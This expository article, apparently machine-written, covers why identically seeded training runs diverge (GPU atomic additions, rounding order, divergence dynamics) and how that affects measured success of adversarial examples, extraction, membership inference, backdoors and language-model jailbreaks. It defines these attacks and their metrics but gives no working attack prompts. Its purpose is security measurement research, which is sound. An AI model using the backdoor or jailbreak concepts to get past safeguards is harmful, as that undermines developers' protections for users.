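# Run-to-run nondeterminism in deep-learning training and its effect on measured attack success

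## What run-to-run nondeterminism is and why attack results depend on it

Training a neural network twice with the same code, data and random seed usually produces two different models. Such differences are called run-to-run nondeterminism. They can appear even when the script has no mistakes, because they come from the software and hardware that carry out the arithmetic. They matter in security research because researchers measure an attack on one trained model and often draw conclusions about the attack in general, or about a defense or training method.

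The effect is easy to test. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures, 50 times with identical seeds and 50 times with a new seed for each run. The identical-seed runs all started from the same numbers and saw the same examples in the same order. If the seed controlled everything, those 50 models would be identical. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) also begins with the expectation that the outcomes of two same-seed models should overlap completely, and explains that they don't because something below the level of the script also varies, and the script cannot set it.

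### Parameters, seeds and kernels

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters (or weights). Training begins with random values and improves them in small steps. At each step the program takes a mini-batch, a small group of training examples, and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the network's answers are. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

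θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

Here θ(t) stands for the parameters after t steps, g(t) for the gradient on the current mini-batch, and η for the step size. Each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so a change in one step affects all later steps.

Much of the randomness in this process is deliberate. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the usual sources: the initial parameters, the shuffling of the data into mini-batches, random changes to the training examples (such as flipping a picture), and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. A typical script uses several generators, and the *Reproducibility*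 page (2026) in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework, has separate instructions for seeding PyTorch, Python, the numerical library NumPy and the worker processes that load data. Seed noise is the variation between runs that comes from this deliberate randomness. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, call it algorithmic noise.

Implementation noise comes from the way the hardware and its software do arithmetic. A researcher writes the network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The framework calls kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with thousands of units working in parallel. Many kernels come from libraries such as cuDNN, from the chip maker Nvidia. The parallel units may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because the arithmetic is rounded, the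 order can change the last digits of the sum. Setting a random seed does not control this, and Summers and Dinneen point out that a user can only switch the nondeterministic behavior on or off.

Seed noise and implementation noise overlap a little in practice. Zhuang and colleagues observe that shuffling the data also changes the order in which sums over examples accumulate, so changing the seed also changes some of the rounding. Hatta (2026) notes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that when several machines share a training job, the random numbers drawn can depend on how the system schedules the work as well as on the seed.

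Terminology also varies across the literature. Summers and Dinneen use "nondeterminism" for every source of variation, including a changed seed. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems*, call the part that software libraries add "implementation-level variance", and *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) likewise divides the causes into algorithmic and implementation factors. The meaning of a figure for "nondeterminism" therefore depends on whether the researchers held the seeds fixed.

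A same-seed rerun repeats an earlier training run with the same seed, data and settings, but without controlling every bit of the arithmetic. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, where they trained a published language model twice more from its original seed. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, so they differed from each other only through GPU nondeterminism. Each rerun differed from the published model through both GPU nondeterminism and a change of machine.

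### Repeating a run on one machine and on another

Most frameworks offer a deterministic mode, a group of settings that makes a computation repeat bit for bit on the same machine with the same software. The same computation can still give different results on another GPU. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, reserve the term "bitwise reproducibility" for the stronger property that a computation returns identical bits on different hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU, or two GPU models.

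Donaghy and colleagues explain that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own random-number generator, so the same seed produces a different sequence on each. Runs on two of these processors therefore diverge at the first random draw, before rounding differences have had much effect. PyTorch accordingly does not guarantee complete reproducibility across its releases or across platforms, even with identical seeds.

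In a security experiment, "we fixed the seed" can therefore describe quite different degrees of control. A laboratory that used deterministic mode can regenerate its own model and attack it again, but an outside reviewer running the same script on a different GPU should expect a different model. According to Hatta's list of what jointly determines a trained model, the reviewer would have to match the compiler version, the driver, the GPU design and the connections between machines, as well as the code, data and settings.

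### The attacks and what counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal on a given model. The goal depends on the kind of attack. The definitions below mostly follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model misclassifies it. The success rate is the share of modified inputs that receive a wrong label, or the particular wrong label that the attacker wanted. This rate depends on which model the attacker used to design the modifications. Testing examples on a model other than the one they were built against measures whether the attack transfers. This is true even if the second model is a rerun of the first with the same seed,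 because the rerun produces a different model.

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model to learn its architecture or parameters. *Amulet* (2025) describes a common version in which the attacker trains a copy on the original model's outputs. A natural measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label, whether or not the label is correct. A copy can be as accurate as the original but make different mistakes, which lowers its fidelity.

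Zhuang and colleagues define churn as the share of test inputs on which two trained models give different predictions. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can have a churn anywhere from zero, if all their predictions match, to 20%, if they never err on the same input. Fidelity between a copy and its original is one minus their churn, measured on the same inputs. If two same-seed reruns of a model disagree on 4% of inputs, a thief who stole the owner's training script and dataset and ran the training again would get a copy with 96% fidelity. It would be unreasonable to expect higher fidelity from a thief with less access.

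Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if the data came from patients with a rare disease. A simple attack labels a record a member if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the examples it uses. The attack can be scored by its accuracy on a mixture of members and non-members or, more stringently, by the share of members it identifies at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Some attacks also train shadow models, which imitate the target but have training data the attacker knows, so training noise affects the shadow models as well as the target.

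In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training records, or interferes with the model directly, before or during training. Success may mean a general loss of accuracy or wrong predictions on a few chosen inputs, depending on the attacker's aim. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model produce the wrong output when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Its success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model produces the output the attacker chose. Researchers normally also report accuracy on clean inputs, because a backdoor that ruins the model is easy to notice.

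Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around those refusals. A judge, which may be a person, a second model or a crude rule that searches for certain words, determines whether the jailbreak worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the judge is an imperfect stand-in for the researchers' intended success criterion. Because a language model may also answer the same prompt differently on each attempt, Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses to every prompt from every model, which gives a success rate for each prompt as well as for the whole set.

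### One trained model is one draw

With code, data and settings held fixed, a training run produces parameters θ = T(s, ε), where T is the whole training procedure, s is the seed and ε is the implementation noise. An attack on the resulting model has success rate A(θ). The experimenter does not choose ε, and without deterministic mode it changes from run to run. A(θ) is therefore random even for a fixed seed, and an experiment with one trained model yields one draw from its distribution.

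Testing the attack on more inputs gives a more precise estimate of A(θ) for the model at hand, but no information about the value another training run would give. If an attack succeeds half the time, 400 randomly chosen inputs give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and 40,000 inputs reduce it to 0.25. Deterministic mode doesn't show how other runs would differ either, because it produces the same model every time. That is useful for debugging and for checking someone's work, but the repeated model may still be unusual.

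How much run-to-run nondeterminism matters depends on the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the estimate, which is the success rate measured in an experiment, from the estimand, which is the underlying quantity the experimenters want to know. In their example, one jailbreak method scores 0.65 and another scores 0.40 on the same system. The gap describes those trials, and inferring that the first method is better requires further support. Their framework takes the target system as given, which suits a company that wants to know whether its deployed model is safe, because other models that training could have produced are irrelevant to that question. A paper that reports that a defense makes backdoors less successful, or that one training set makes language models easier to jailbreak, has a different estimand. Its claim covers all the models that the training procedure could have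 produced, so testing a single model gives a sample of size one.

Retraining can move three things, and a study that looks at one of them may miss the others:

- Does the average success rate change?
- Does success on individual inputs change?
- Does the ranking of attacks change?

Suppose a language model is trained twice with the same seed, and 50 of 100 jailbreak prompts succeed against each resulting model. The success rate is the same, but the two sets of 50 prompts could be identical or have no prompt in common. The difference may not matter to someone comparing two defenses by their mean success rate, but it is serious for a team that has found 50 working prompts and wants to know whether they will still work after the next training run, and for a person whose presence in a medical dataset an attack has inferred from one model.

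Retraining can change the average success rate of a set of attacks without changing their ranking, and vice versa. Suppose attack X succeeds on 60% of attempts and attack Y on 55%. If a rerun produces a model that is ten points more vulnerable to both, X still leads, but both reported rates are off by ten points. If another rerun lowers X's rate to 57% and raises Y's to 58%, the mean is still 57.5%, but Y now leads, and a paper that presented X as the best available attack would have to withdraw the claim. A ranking's reliability depends on the size of the lead relative to the noise in the difference between the attacks. That noise is small when retraining makes a model easier or harder for all attacks alike. Chang and colleagues analyze a model's mean vulnerability, its vulnerability prompt by prompt, and the attack that works best on it as separate outcomes.

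### Noise in serving a finished model

Measured attack success can also vary without retraining. A language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a list of probabilities. Users can have it always take the most probable token instead, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites evidence that even this deterministic decoding does not always give the same output twice, because rounding, kernel choice and run-time conditions can affect a model whose parameters are fixed. A similar problem affects formal verification of image classifiers, where a program tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter the label. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), results from a recent competition for such programs showed that the same verification can give different results on different hardware.

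This serving noise needs to be measured separately, which an experimenter can do by saving one model's parameters and running the whole attack, including the judge, against them several times. Variation across these runs doesn't come from training, so the spread between separately trained models is evidence of run-to-run nondeterminism in training only to the extent that it exceeds this variation.

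## Finding where the order of operations changes between runs

Rounding happens in every training run, so finding the source of implementation noise means finding the operations that add numbers in a different order from run to run.

### Why the order of a sum matters

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, wherever its decimal point lies. The gap between neighboring values therefore grows with the values themselves. It is about 0.0000001 near 1, and 8 near 100 million. Adding the same three numbers in two groupings gives two answers:

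(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The exact value of the second bracket is −99,999,999. No 32-bit floating-point number has that value, so the processor rounds to the nearest one, −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that grouping the numbers differently can change the result. It is still commutative (a + b always equals b + a), so the order of addition can only affect sums of three or more numbers.

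Most cases are much milder. In *Nondeterministic Impact of CPU Multithreading on Training Deep Learning Systems*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues add 1/6, 2/3 and 3/7 and get 1.2619048 or 1.2619047, depending on which pair they add first. The relative error can be larger in gradients, because they often sum positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. A rounding error made while the running total was large then remains in a small result.

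The longer a sum, the more its rounding error can vary with the order of addition. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added up lists of random 64-bit numbers before and after shuffling them. The two sums differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ with a million. Training mostly uses 32 bits or fewer, and 32-bit rounding is about 500 million times coarser than 64-bit rounding.

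The same paper also shows with a simple example that fixing the order of addition is enough to make a sum repeatable. Ten runs of an ordinary parallel sum on a CPU gave five different results, which differed only in the last digits. When the program forced the threads to add in sequence, all ten runs agreed to the last bit because the sum was rounded the same way each time.

### Where the order varies in training

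Some operations change their order on every run, while others change it only when the hardware, data shape or number of devices changes. Nvidia makes a similar distinction for its parallel sums, which can come with no guarantee of the same result, a guarantee for repeated calls on one GPU, or a guarantee across GPUs.

| Place in training | Varies between runs on one machine? | What else changes the result |
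|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions in scatter and index operations and some backward passes | Yes | GPU model, other work on the GPU |
| Choosing an algorithm by timing it | Yes, if the feature is on | GPU model, input size, library version |
| Matrix products | Normally no | GPU model, matrix shape, library version |
| Sums across CPU threads | Often no | Number of threads |
| Gradient sums across devices | Normally no, if the communication pattern stays fixed | Number of devices, how they are connected |
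| Parallel data loading | Only if seeding or ordering is incomplete | Number of loading processes |
| Asynchronous updates | Yes | Number and speed of the workers |

**Atomic additions.** Thousands of GPU threads may need to add a number to the same place in memory. An atomic addition lets one thread read the current total, add its number and write the result back before any other thread can interfere. No contribution is lost, but the numbers are added in the order the threads arrive, which can change between runs. *Deterministic Atomic Buffering* (Chou, Ng and colleagues) traces these changes to the GPU's schedulers and the state of its memory. For example, a group of threads may have to wait because its data is not in the cache, whose contents depend on the kernels that ran earlier.

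The PyTorch operations `index_add` and `scatter_reduce` work this way. `index_add` adds the rows of one array to selected rows of another, and `scatter_reduce` combines all the values that share a destination. Graph neural networks use them to sum the messages arriving at each node.

Computing gradients in the backward pass can create the same pattern even when the forward pass has no such operation. A language model looks up the same row of its embedding table every time a common word occurs. The lookup involves no addition, but the gradient for that row is a sum over all the occurrences. In a convolution, one weight acts at every position in a picture, and its gradient collects a term from each. This is why backward passes make up much of the lists of affected operations. PyTorch's documentation page for deterministic mode, *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, lists 22 operations without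 a deterministic version, 13 of which vary only when the program computes gradients. According to Nvidia's cuDNN page *Odds and Ends*, most routines produce identical bits across runs on GPUs of the same architecture. The page lists certain algorithms for convolution gradients and the backward pass of max pooling as exceptions, because they use atomic additions.

The order of operations can also change between runs in the attention layers of language models. PyTorch has three fast implementations of attention that are deterministic in the forward pass but, by default, not in the backward pass. One uses atomic additions, and another may split a sum into parts to save time. Post-training a language model twice on the same GPU can therefore produce different parameters, even if every forward operation is deterministic.

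**Choosing an algorithm by timing it.** cuDNN has several algorithms for the same convolution, which add in different orders. PyTorch's optional benchmarking feature times them when a new input size first appears, then uses the fastest for the rest of the process. If two algorithms are almost equally fast, timing noise can decide between them, so the next run may use the other one even on the same machine. Detecting this requires comparing separate processes, because calling the layer twice within one process reuses the first choice. PyTorch's compiler also times alternative versions of its kernels, and according to the PyTorch documentation, the numerical results of sums are very sensitive to which version it picks.

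Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products. A GPU library divides the work into blocks and may also split a long sum into pieces, which it adds together at the end. This division normally stays the same from run to run. According to the documentation of Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, as quoted by a user in *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, results are guaranteed to be bit-identical on every run with the same software version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units. Programs that run several streams of work at once need an extra setting to get this guarantee.

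Changing the shape of the matrices or using a different GPU can change the blocks. Nvidia warns that the same function with the same inputs may return different bits if the memory layout, the architecture or the number of threads changes. Halving the batch size to fit a smaller GPU may therefore change the order of the additions, in addition to any effect the batch size has on training itself. When the inputs are in a short number format, the running totals can still be more precise. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* explains that 16-bit matrix products typically accumulate in 32 bits.

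**Sums across CPU threads.** Training on a CPU avoids the GPU's schedulers but still involves parallel addition. Xiao and colleagues trained five published projects in virtual machines with 1, 2, 6 or 12 CPU threads. With fixed seeds, three of the projects gave identical evaluation results in repeated runs at the same thread count but different results when the count changed. Descriptions of such experiments should therefore include the thread count, but only 22% of the 245 projects that Xiao and colleagues examined specify even the hardware. Fixing the thread count is not always sufficient, because the matrix routines described in Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* can give different results from run to run on the same inputs unless the user selects a special mode.

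**Gradient sums across devices.** When several GPUs share a mini-batch, each computes a gradient on its own examples, and a communication library adds the gradients. With four devices, it might compute ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄ or (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄). The order of addition depends on whether the library passes data around a ring or up a tree, how it splits the data into chunks, and how the machines are connected. The order stays the same between runs if none of these change.

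The order of operations may change between runs on a shared cluster, because the job scheduler can assign different machines to a repeat of the same job. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which the loss drifted differently on different types of machine. The Python code was the same, but the communication library had chosen a different communication tree. Engineers needed three days to find the cause by hand. Changing the number of GPUs changes the order more directly, because it moves examples from one partial sum to another. Nvidia's 2019 slides, *Determinism in Deep Learning*, list the number of GPUs and the distribution setup among the things that must match for bit-exact repeats.

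Parallel data loading can change the data the network receives, which can have a far larger immediate effect than rounding. Several processes usually prepare the training examples while the GPU works. PyTorch reseeds its own random number generator in each process, but a pipeline that flips or crops pictures with another library's random numbers needs to seed that library separately. The order of the data can also change between runs if the loader delivers mini-batches as they are completed. With complete seeding and a fixed order, each run on the same machine loads the same data, but changing the number of loading processes may still change which random numbers are used for which picture.

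In asynchronous training, each worker computes a gradient and applies it to the shared parameters without waiting for the others. Its gradient may be out of date by then, because other workers may have changed the parameters since it started. Small differences in when workers finish change the parameters they use to compute later gradients, so the result varies between runs, even on one machine. Exact arithmetic would not remove this variation, because the gradients are computed at different parameters. Synchronous training avoids it by waiting for all workers to finish before changing the parameters.

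Programming mistakes can look just like these sources. An operation may read uninitialized memory, or two threads may write to the same location without an atomic instruction. Zhou and colleagues found an error of the second kind in the backward pass of PyTorch's embedding operation, where it had been present for seven years. Correct programs ordinarily produce rounding noise, but this error corrupted a few rows of the gradient. An experimenter who finds a difference between runs should therefore identify the operation that caused it before treating it as harmless.

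### How much the order of atomic additions changes

The order in which a GPU carries out atomic additions is normally hidden, since the program receives only the final total. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, recovered it directly to help explain why some classifiers' outputs varied on identical inputs. They summed 20 lists of a million positive numbers each, repeated each test ten times, and recorded the running total at every atomic addition. Because the numbers were positive, the total rose with each addition, so sorting the recorded totals gave the order.

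Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how closely the orders from two runs agree. It equals the share of pairs of additions that kept the same order minus the share that swapped. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1. On a GH200, a recent Nvidia data-center GPU, τ ranged from 0.31 to 0.70, and its distribution peaked at 0.66. About 17% of pairs swapped at the peak, and about a third swapped at the bottom of the range. The GPU was running no other workload, so reserving a GPU for one job does not make its atomic additions happen in the same order every time.

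Shanmugavelu and colleagues then ran a large matrix multiplication concurrently on the same GPU and compared the new orders with those produced without it. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.73, with a mean of 0.67. The researchers conclude that other workloads significantly influence the order. The range was almost the same as before, though, and the clearer change is that the distribution had one peak without the matrix multiplication and two with it. The distributions were narrower on the older V100, so the amount of reordering on one GPU model does not reliably predict the amount on another.

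The team also tested six partition configurations on a GH200, which can act as up to seven smaller GPUs for different users. The correlations fell as the partitions gained processing units, so someone who rents part of a cloud GPU may see less reordering than someone with the whole chip. Capping the GPU's power, which slows its clock, made no notable difference.

These figures come from one simple sum and can't be applied to a training kernel, but they do show that the orders are far from random shuffles, which would give correlations near 0. Repeated runs on one GPU may therefore produce only some of the results that rounding makes possible. In another test in the 2025 paper, 1,000 identical runs of one calculation on an H100 gave results that covered about a third of the range produced by deliberately rearranging the terms. If ten reruns agree closely, that is good evidence about that GPU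 in that state, but weaker evidence about a busier GPU or a different GPU model.

The distribution of the errors is also hard to predict. Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2024) found that the errors were close to normally distributed when groups of threads added their numbers in a fixed order and atomic additions combined only the groups' totals. When every number was added to the total atomically, the errors on a V100 were not normally distributed. The researchers could not explain why, because Nvidia does not publish the details of its scheduler. Adding normally distributed noise to a sum is therefore not a safe substitute for running the sum repeatedly.

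### Tests of individual operations

PyTorch's documentation lists the operations that may vary between runs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2024) tested these operations on an H100 with many different settings, using 10,000 runs. They measured the share of output elements that differed between two versions of the result, and the average relative difference per element.

Only nine operations varied: three kinds of transposed convolution (a layer often used to enlarge images), the running sum `cumsum`, and five that write or add to indexed positions, including `index_add` and `scatter_reduce`. The average difference was largest for `index_add`, at about 5 parts per million, and never exceeded about half a part per million for `cumsum`. Six of the nine did not vary at all under some settings.

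The size of the input mattered most, because a larger input gives the threads more opportunities to run in a different order. With `scatter_reduce` on 2,000 numbers, usually between 0.5% and 1% of the output elements differed. With large inputs to `scatter_reduce` and `index_add`, nearly all the output elements could differ. A quick test on a small array can therefore pass even though the same operation varies at the size used in training. Similarly, the many listed operations that never varied in these tests may still vary on another GPU or with larger inputs.

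A single nondeterministic operation can make every training run produce a different model. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph network 1,000 times to sort scientific papers into seven subjects, with `index_add` as the only source of nondeterminism. Each run made ten passes over the data and took a fraction of a second. All 1,000 models had different parameters, although their losses were similar. The trained network also used `index_add` to make predictions, so the team tested the two stages separately. Varying only the predictions changed the outputs by 2.6 parts per million on average, varying only the training changed them by 4.3, and varying both changed them by 5.1. Nondeterminism during prediction was a sizable part of the total in this network, and someone who compared only the outputs of two models would have attributed some of it to training.

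Speed is one reason such operations remain the default. On the H100, the deterministic version of `index_add` took 161 microseconds, while the ordinary version took 13. But for a plain sum, the best deterministic method was at most a few percent slower than the fastest atomic one on the two Nvidia GPUs tested, and it was faster on an AMD GPU.

The tests also exposed gaps in the documentation. Shanmugavelu and colleagues expected from PyTorch's documentation that `scatter_reduce` could run deterministically, but requesting this raised an error. They warn that the documentation's lists "may be erroneous or incomplete". PyTorch has since revised its pages, but two current ones still contradict each other. The general page on reproducibility gives `index_add_` on a GPU as an example of an operation that has no deterministic version and raises an error when one is requested. According to the list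 of operations, `index_add` becomes deterministic on request, which agrees with the timing above.

The lists also change between releases. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* once listed the backward pass of three-dimensional max pooling among the operations without a deterministic version, but now lists it among those with one. An experimenter should check the list for the installed release, then test the operations the network uses at their real sizes. No list covers custom kernels from other developers.

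### Tracing a difference to its operation

Comparing losses is a poor way to find the source of a difference. The loss combines millions of operations into one number, and by the time two loss curves visibly separate, nearly every parameter may differ. Comparing exact bits finds the first difference much sooner. The usual tool is a hash, a short number computed from all the bits of an array, so that the two runs need to store and compare only the hashes. The search goes from the step to the array (or tensor) and then to the operation:

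1. Start the same script twice, in fresh processes on the same machine, with the same seeds. Hash the parameters before the first step. If they already differ, the fault lies in the seeding or in the file from which the parameters came.
2. Hash all the parameters after every training step, along with the values the optimizer carries from step to step. Compare the two logs and find the first step that differs.
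3. Restore the state just before that step and run the step again in both processes. This time, hash the mini-batch, the output of each layer, each gradient and each updated parameter, in the order in which the program computes them. Find the first tensor that differs.
4. Look at the operation that produced this tensor. If its inputs match and its output doesn't, save the inputs and call the operation alone many times. If the output varies, the search is over.

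If a run has saved only occasional checkpoints, the second stage can work by bisection. If the two runs' middle checkpoints match, the first difference comes later; otherwise, it comes earlier. Ten comparisons are enough for about 1,000 checkpoints. This relies on the two runs never returning to identical bits after they separate, which is nearly always true in practice. When parameters are stored in a low-precision format, rounding the update can also erase a tiny difference in a gradient, so the gradients may first differ at an earlier step than the parameters do.

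The state that Zhou and colleagues restore includes the parameters, the random-number generators, the optimizer, the position in the data and the counters that control the learning-rate schedule. The runs may still match when the step is repeated, because atomic additions can happen to give the same result in both. The experimenter then has to repeat the step or continue until the runs separate again.

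The first point where two runs differ narrows the search. If the mini-batches differ, that points to the data loader. If all the forward outputs match but a gradient differs, the most likely cause is an atomic addition in a backward pass. If each device's gradient matches but the combined gradient differs, the communication library changed the order in which it adds them. If a convolution gives one result throughout the first process and another throughout the second, the library probably chose the convolution algorithm by timing the alternatives and picked a different one in each process.

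PyTorch now has a tool for the last two stages. *DebugMode*, by Pawakapan and Yu, shows how to log every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs, then compare two logs to find the first mismatch. The feature is a prototype and requires PyTorch 2.10 or later. Its default hash is the sum of the absolute values in the tensor. This usefully gives similar tensors similar hashes, but it can miss small differences because they can cancel or be lost when the sum is rounded.

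Zhou and colleagues instead combine all the bits with exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that returns 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. XOR involves no rounding and gives the same result in any order, so the GPU can compute it in parallel without adding noise. Changing a single bit always changes the hash, and two randomly different tensors have about a one in four billion chance of sharing a hash. The hash misses swapped rows and pairs of identical changes, which cancel out. When the team replaced XOR with a simple sum, OpGuard still identified the exact operation behind 14 of 20 production faults but missed it for the other six.

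One of the 20 faults was the embedding error described above. The two runs matched until step 3,080, when the embedding gradient differed, and at the next step the losses differed by only 0.00001. Engineers had spent five days investigating it by hand, while comparing hashes took them about 15 minutes. Checking every operation nearly doubled the training time, and a lighter mode added 25% to 45%. A tool that made the GPU wait at every check was slower still, and it changed the timing so much that four of the faults no longer appeared. If runs suddenly agree when logging is on, the logging may therefore be hiding the fault.

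OpGuard fixes the seeds, the library algorithms and the communication pattern before it compares runs, because it is designed to find errors. To learn why an ordinary training script does not repeat, an experimenter should leave the script's settings unchanged for the first comparison. The search will then usually end at a legitimate operation such as an atomic addition. Each search finds only one source, since the first mismatch may account for every difference after it. After replacing or fixing the operation, the experimenter has to restart both runs to look for the next source.

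## How a rounding difference becomes a different set of parameters

Rounding differences enter at the first training step and start very small. Chang and colleagues trained three language models, each with a billion parameters, from the same initial parameters, with the same seed, code and settings, and compared them step by step. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 parameter tensors already differed, but the total difference was 2.5 millionths of the size of the parameters. After 100 steps it was about 2%. The logged loss, which has four digits, first differed between steps 7 and 26. Two of the runs shared a machine. The third ran on another machine with the same GPU model, and differed from those two hardly any more than they differed from each other.

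Image classifiers behave similarly. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that parameters diverged within 100 steps on a GPU even with everything else held constant. On a CPU, removing the deliberate randomness eliminated churn, which is disagreement between the predictions of models from different runs.

### Training as a repeated map

A gradient step turns one set of parameters into another, and training repeats this thousands of times. Suppose two runs see the same mini-batches, but their parameters differ by a small vector δ(t). Subtracting one run's gradient step from the other's gives

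δ(t+1) = δ(t) − η · [g(θ(t) + δ(t)) − g(θ(t))] ≈ (I − ηH) · δ(t)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh. With a step size η of 0.1:

- If h = 5, the factor is 0.5. The loss forms a valley, both runs move toward the same bottom, and the difference halves.
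- If h = −1, the factor is 1.1. The loss forms a ridge, and the runs move apart by 10% per step.
- If h = 25, the factor is −1.5. The valley is so narrow that both runs overshoot the bottom, and the difference changes sign and grows by half.

A difference between two runs' parameters grows in any direction where the curvature of the loss is negative or greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If it grows by 10% per step, a difference of 0.0000001 reaches 1 in about 170 steps. The difference may shrink in most directions, but the directions in which it grows soon account for most of it.

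Neural networks often train close to the 2/η threshold. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) trained a three-layer network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with many step sizes. At moderate step sizes, the curvature in the steepest direction ended close to 2/η, and the size of the final parameters changed smoothly with the step size. At large step sizes, tiny changes in the step size produced unpredictably different final parameters.

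The formula simplifies real training. It holds only while the difference is small, and H changes at every step. Nondeterministic kernels also add a new rounding difference at each step, so the growth that Chang and colleagues measured includes both new differences and the enlargement of old ones. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) defines the state of training as the parameters together with auxiliary values, such as the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. A rounding difference in those values reaches the parameters at the next step.

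### One bit in one weight

Summers and Dinneen tested how far a single tiny difference can grow when no other differences are introduced. They trained a ResNet-14, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in deterministic mode, reaching 90.0% accuracy. They then repeated the training but changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

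After one epoch, a full pass over the training data, the two models had accuracies of 25.74% and 25.56%, a gap of 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 points after three, when one model was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. With 50,000 training pictures in batches of 512, three epochs are fewer than 300 steps.

The accuracy gap then closed almost completely. The altered model finished at 90.12%, but it was still a different model. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models this way, changing a different random bit each time, and two of them disagreed on 10.6% of the test pictures on average. When the researchers instead varied everything, including all the initial weights, the churn was 10.7%. In their other experiments too, a one-bit change usually had almost the full effect:

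| Model and data | Churn after a one-bit change | Churn with all noise sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One hidden layer (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| One hidden layer (fully connected), CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (a large picture collection) | 20.6% | 20.7% |
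| Small recurrent language model, Penn Treebank (news text) | 17.7% | 17.4% |

These results explain why the sources of noise that Summers and Dinneen compared had such similar effects. Any source that changes the parameters at all sets off the same growth in the difference between runs. More precise arithmetic therefore does little to make a model repeatable unless it removes that difference entirely.

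Linear models are the exception. When a linear model is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, its loss is convex, meaning that the curvature is never negative. If the step size is also small enough, the factor 1 − ηh stays between −1 and 1 in every direction and no difference can grow. In the experiment, the altered linear models stayed extremely close together throughout training, and no test prediction changed. Adding a single hidden layer made the final loss vary at least 10,000 times as much.

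Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment with a somewhat larger change, multiplying one random weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. The test closest to a real rounding difference, using 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic for only the first step, had a similar effect.

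Jordan also found that the result depends on the length of training. In short runs, changing one weight gave a churn of 7.0% to 7.5%, while changing the seeds gave about 8.5%. The outputs of the 1,000 graph networks that Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained may also have stayed so close because the runs were too short for the differences to grow much.

Summers and Dinneen looked for training settings that would prevent the growth and found none. They tried different amounts of momentum, the Adam optimizer, limits on the size of the gradient, other learning rates, and training lengths from 50 to 2,000 epochs.

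### Measuring the distance between two models

Two sets of parameters can differ a great deal without the models behaving differently, so the choice of measure matters. The simplest is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two parameter vectors:

‖θ − θ′‖ = √[(θ₁ − θ′₁)² + (θ₂ − θ′₂)² + …]

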